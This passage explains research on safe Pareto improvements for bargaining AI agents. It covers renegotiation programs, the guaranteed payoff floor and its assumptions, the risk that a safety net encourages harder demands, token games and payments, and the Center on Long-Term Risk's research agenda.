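Suppose Row is utilitarian and its ordinary program always plays B, while Column is egalitarian and its ordinary program always plays S. The renegotiation programs detect the clash and look for a better outcome. The original demands still decide the outcome against a partner that does not renegotiate.

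Agents can agree more easily when each proposes a set of outcomes instead of a single one. If Row proposed only payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and Column proposed only 2 and 2, they would clash again. With sets, each can also accept less attractive outcomes that it still prefers to a clash.

### The guaranteed floor

Under certain assumptions, renegotiation guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the asymmetric game, the efficient outcomes are B, which pays Row 4 and Column 1, S, which pays each of them 2, and lotteries between B and S. Row's lowest payoff is 2 and Column's is 1, so the floor is (2, 1), compared with (0, 0) for a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this floor the Pareto meet minimum.

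The agents can reach the floor with a shared lottery that selects B, S or a deliberate mismatch with equal probability. Row then expects (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2, and Column expects (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. The planned mismatch is wasteful, but it protects each agent's bargaining position. Each agent gets only what it would have got by giving way completely, so neither gains by refusing to.

To see why both agents would accept the floor, suppose each adds certain outcomes to its set after a clash:

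| Agent | Row's payoff in the added outcomes | Column's payoff in the added outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Column | 2 | 1 to 2 |

The only outcome on both lists is (2, 1). Row risks little by adding its list, because Column gets at most 1 from it and could get 1 by accepting B. If Row also offered (3, 1.5), Column could gain 0.5 by refusing B, and Row might lose a deal worth 4. The same reasoning applies to Column's list.

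Row must still be able to vary its set depending on Column's set. Suppose some versions of Column would accept a deal that pays Row 3.5 and Column 0.9. If Row always offered the floor of (2, 1) as well, the selection rule might select that instead. Row should therefore add the floor only where it would not displace a deal that Row prefers.

This guarantee doesn't require a shared standard of fairness. A utilitarian agent prefers (2, 1) to a clash because the total is 3 instead of 0, and an egalitarian agent prefers it because the worse-off agent gets 1 instead of 0. Norm-adaptive agents can do better than the guarantee if they accept a common standard.

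Renegotiation guarantees nothing above the floor, even over many rounds. If each agent expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions until then. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs can leave both agents arbitrarily close to the floor, even if every round brings some improvement.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof uses several assumptions about what the agents can do and what they believe:

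| Assumption | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| Each program can read the other and work out what its ordinary program would do | To recognise a renegotiating partner and detect a clash |
| Both agents know all the payoffs and can use a shared lottery | To calculate the floor and carry it out |
| The agents choose their programs independently | To rule out one agent's choice influencing the other's |
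| Each agent is certain that a partner that doesn't renegotiate will treat its renegotiation program like the ordinary program inside it | To show that being willing to renegotiate costs nothing |
| Each agent is certain that its partner won't withdraw other offers because it adds the outcomes in its list | To show that adding those outcomes costs nothing |
| Adding outcomes that both agents like at least as much as the selected one never leaves either worse off | To make the selection rule safe |
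| An agent that expects the same payoff either way accepts more outcomes | To show that agents will actually offer the floor |

The two assumptions about certainty are the most open to dispute. They are plausible if a partner gains nothing by punishing an agent for being willing to renegotiate. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a partner might look only at whether an agent renegotiates, and bargain harder with every agent that does.

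### Agents may insist on different improvements

Agents who disagree about the original plan can also disagree about how to improve on a clash. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, a new option lets the first country peacefully annex the desert if both countries demand it. The first country would prefer an improvement that uses this option, while the other would prefer the original improvement.

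A country can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands, since by definition neither loses from it. If both countries did this, they would need another way to choose, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a lesser problem. With DiGiovanni and colleagues' sets, an agent doesn't have to accept everything its partner proposes, and both still get at least the floor.

The companies must also use the same selection rule. Choosing one is a pure coordination problem. It doesn't matter which rule they choose, because a company that dislikes a rule can change its set of acceptable outcomes instead. For example, if both sets contain only the same single outcome, every rule selects it. The companies can still disagree about how far above the floor to go.

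### A cushion may encourage higher demands

An agent that expects a safety net may take more risks. In the asymmetric game, Column should normally insist on S only if it thinks Row will play S with a probability above 1/3. If every mismatch paid (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), Column would always get 1 from playing B, but 1 or 2 from playing S. For each agent, insisting on its preferred option would then be at least as good as giving in, whatever the other did. Both might therefore insist and get (2, 1), even if they would otherwise have agreed on B, which pays Row 4.

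One reply is to renegotiate only with agents whose demands do not depend on the safety net. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent's strategy participation-independent if it makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part. If Column's strategy has this property, Row loses no bargaining power by taking part, because refusing would not have lowered Column's demand. Renegotiation programs have this property when the agents choose them independently, since each contains an ordinary program that makes the same demand either way.

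But a developer may have written a tougher ordinary program because it expected the safety net. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the partner would refuse. Its strategy is participation-independent but fails a stricter test that the agenda calls foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not settled whether partners should insist on this test.

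The agenda also identifies a weakness in the published algorithm. An agent that adds the floor outcomes as the proof describes offers them to any partner that uses this kind of renegotiation, even one that has made its own set less generous, so such a partner has little to lose by bargaining harder. The agent could instead withhold the floor outcomes from any partner that bargains harder because of the offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this fix to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

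### Agents may be unable to verify each other

The haulier may not want to show the warehouse its agent's code. Even if it shows the code, the warehouse needs to know what the agent would have demanded from a partner that refused to renegotiate. Otherwise the warehouse can't tell whether the option to renegotiate has led the haulier to demand more.

Alternatively, agents can make promises that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games, in which players write down moves and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have promised to carry out a particular outcome or lottery for each combination. Observers don't need to read anyone's code to check whether the players keep this promise.

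In their example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can send its navy or make an announcement:

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The countries therefore face the same strategic problem and should play the same way, but no outcome is worse for either of them than in the original game. They get the higher payoffs through lotteries that include actions they would normally avoid, such as claiming the whole seaway instead of only the disputed part.

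Token games of this kind can't help Row and Column. B and S are already efficient, so the token game must leave the payoffs from both unchanged. A rescaling like the one in the seaway game that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave every payoff unchanged, so a clash still gives a payoff of 0.

Payments between the companies can get around this obstacle. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets players promise transfers that depend on their token moves. In the asymmetric game, if both choose the token for S, the companies could play B and have Row pay 1 to Column, which leaves Row with 3 and Column with 2. If both choose the token for B, Row still gets 4 and Column 1. After a clash, they could use a lottery and a payment to give 2 to Row and 0 to Column. Each of Row's payoffs moves halfway towards 4 and Column's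 stay the same, so the strategic problem does not change.

Payments don't help in the symmetric game, because B and S already have the highest possible total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider contracts with an outside investor who buys a claim on the token game's result. These contracts can produce a safe improvement in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

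### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent them from doing so. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a conflict left nobody able to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, and whether they understand the concept when researchers explain it. In the group's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given substantial background material. The group plans to build a benchmark to show which parts of the research AI systems can do reliably.

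Much of the remaining theoretical work concerns timing and verification. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lets agents commit at different times, develop new abilities and make partial commitments. It doesn't assume that they can verify complicated conditional promises, but it still assumes that all their commitments are credible and that they have no private information. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument for the floor doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but the researchers still have to check what happens when one agent can influence another by committing first.
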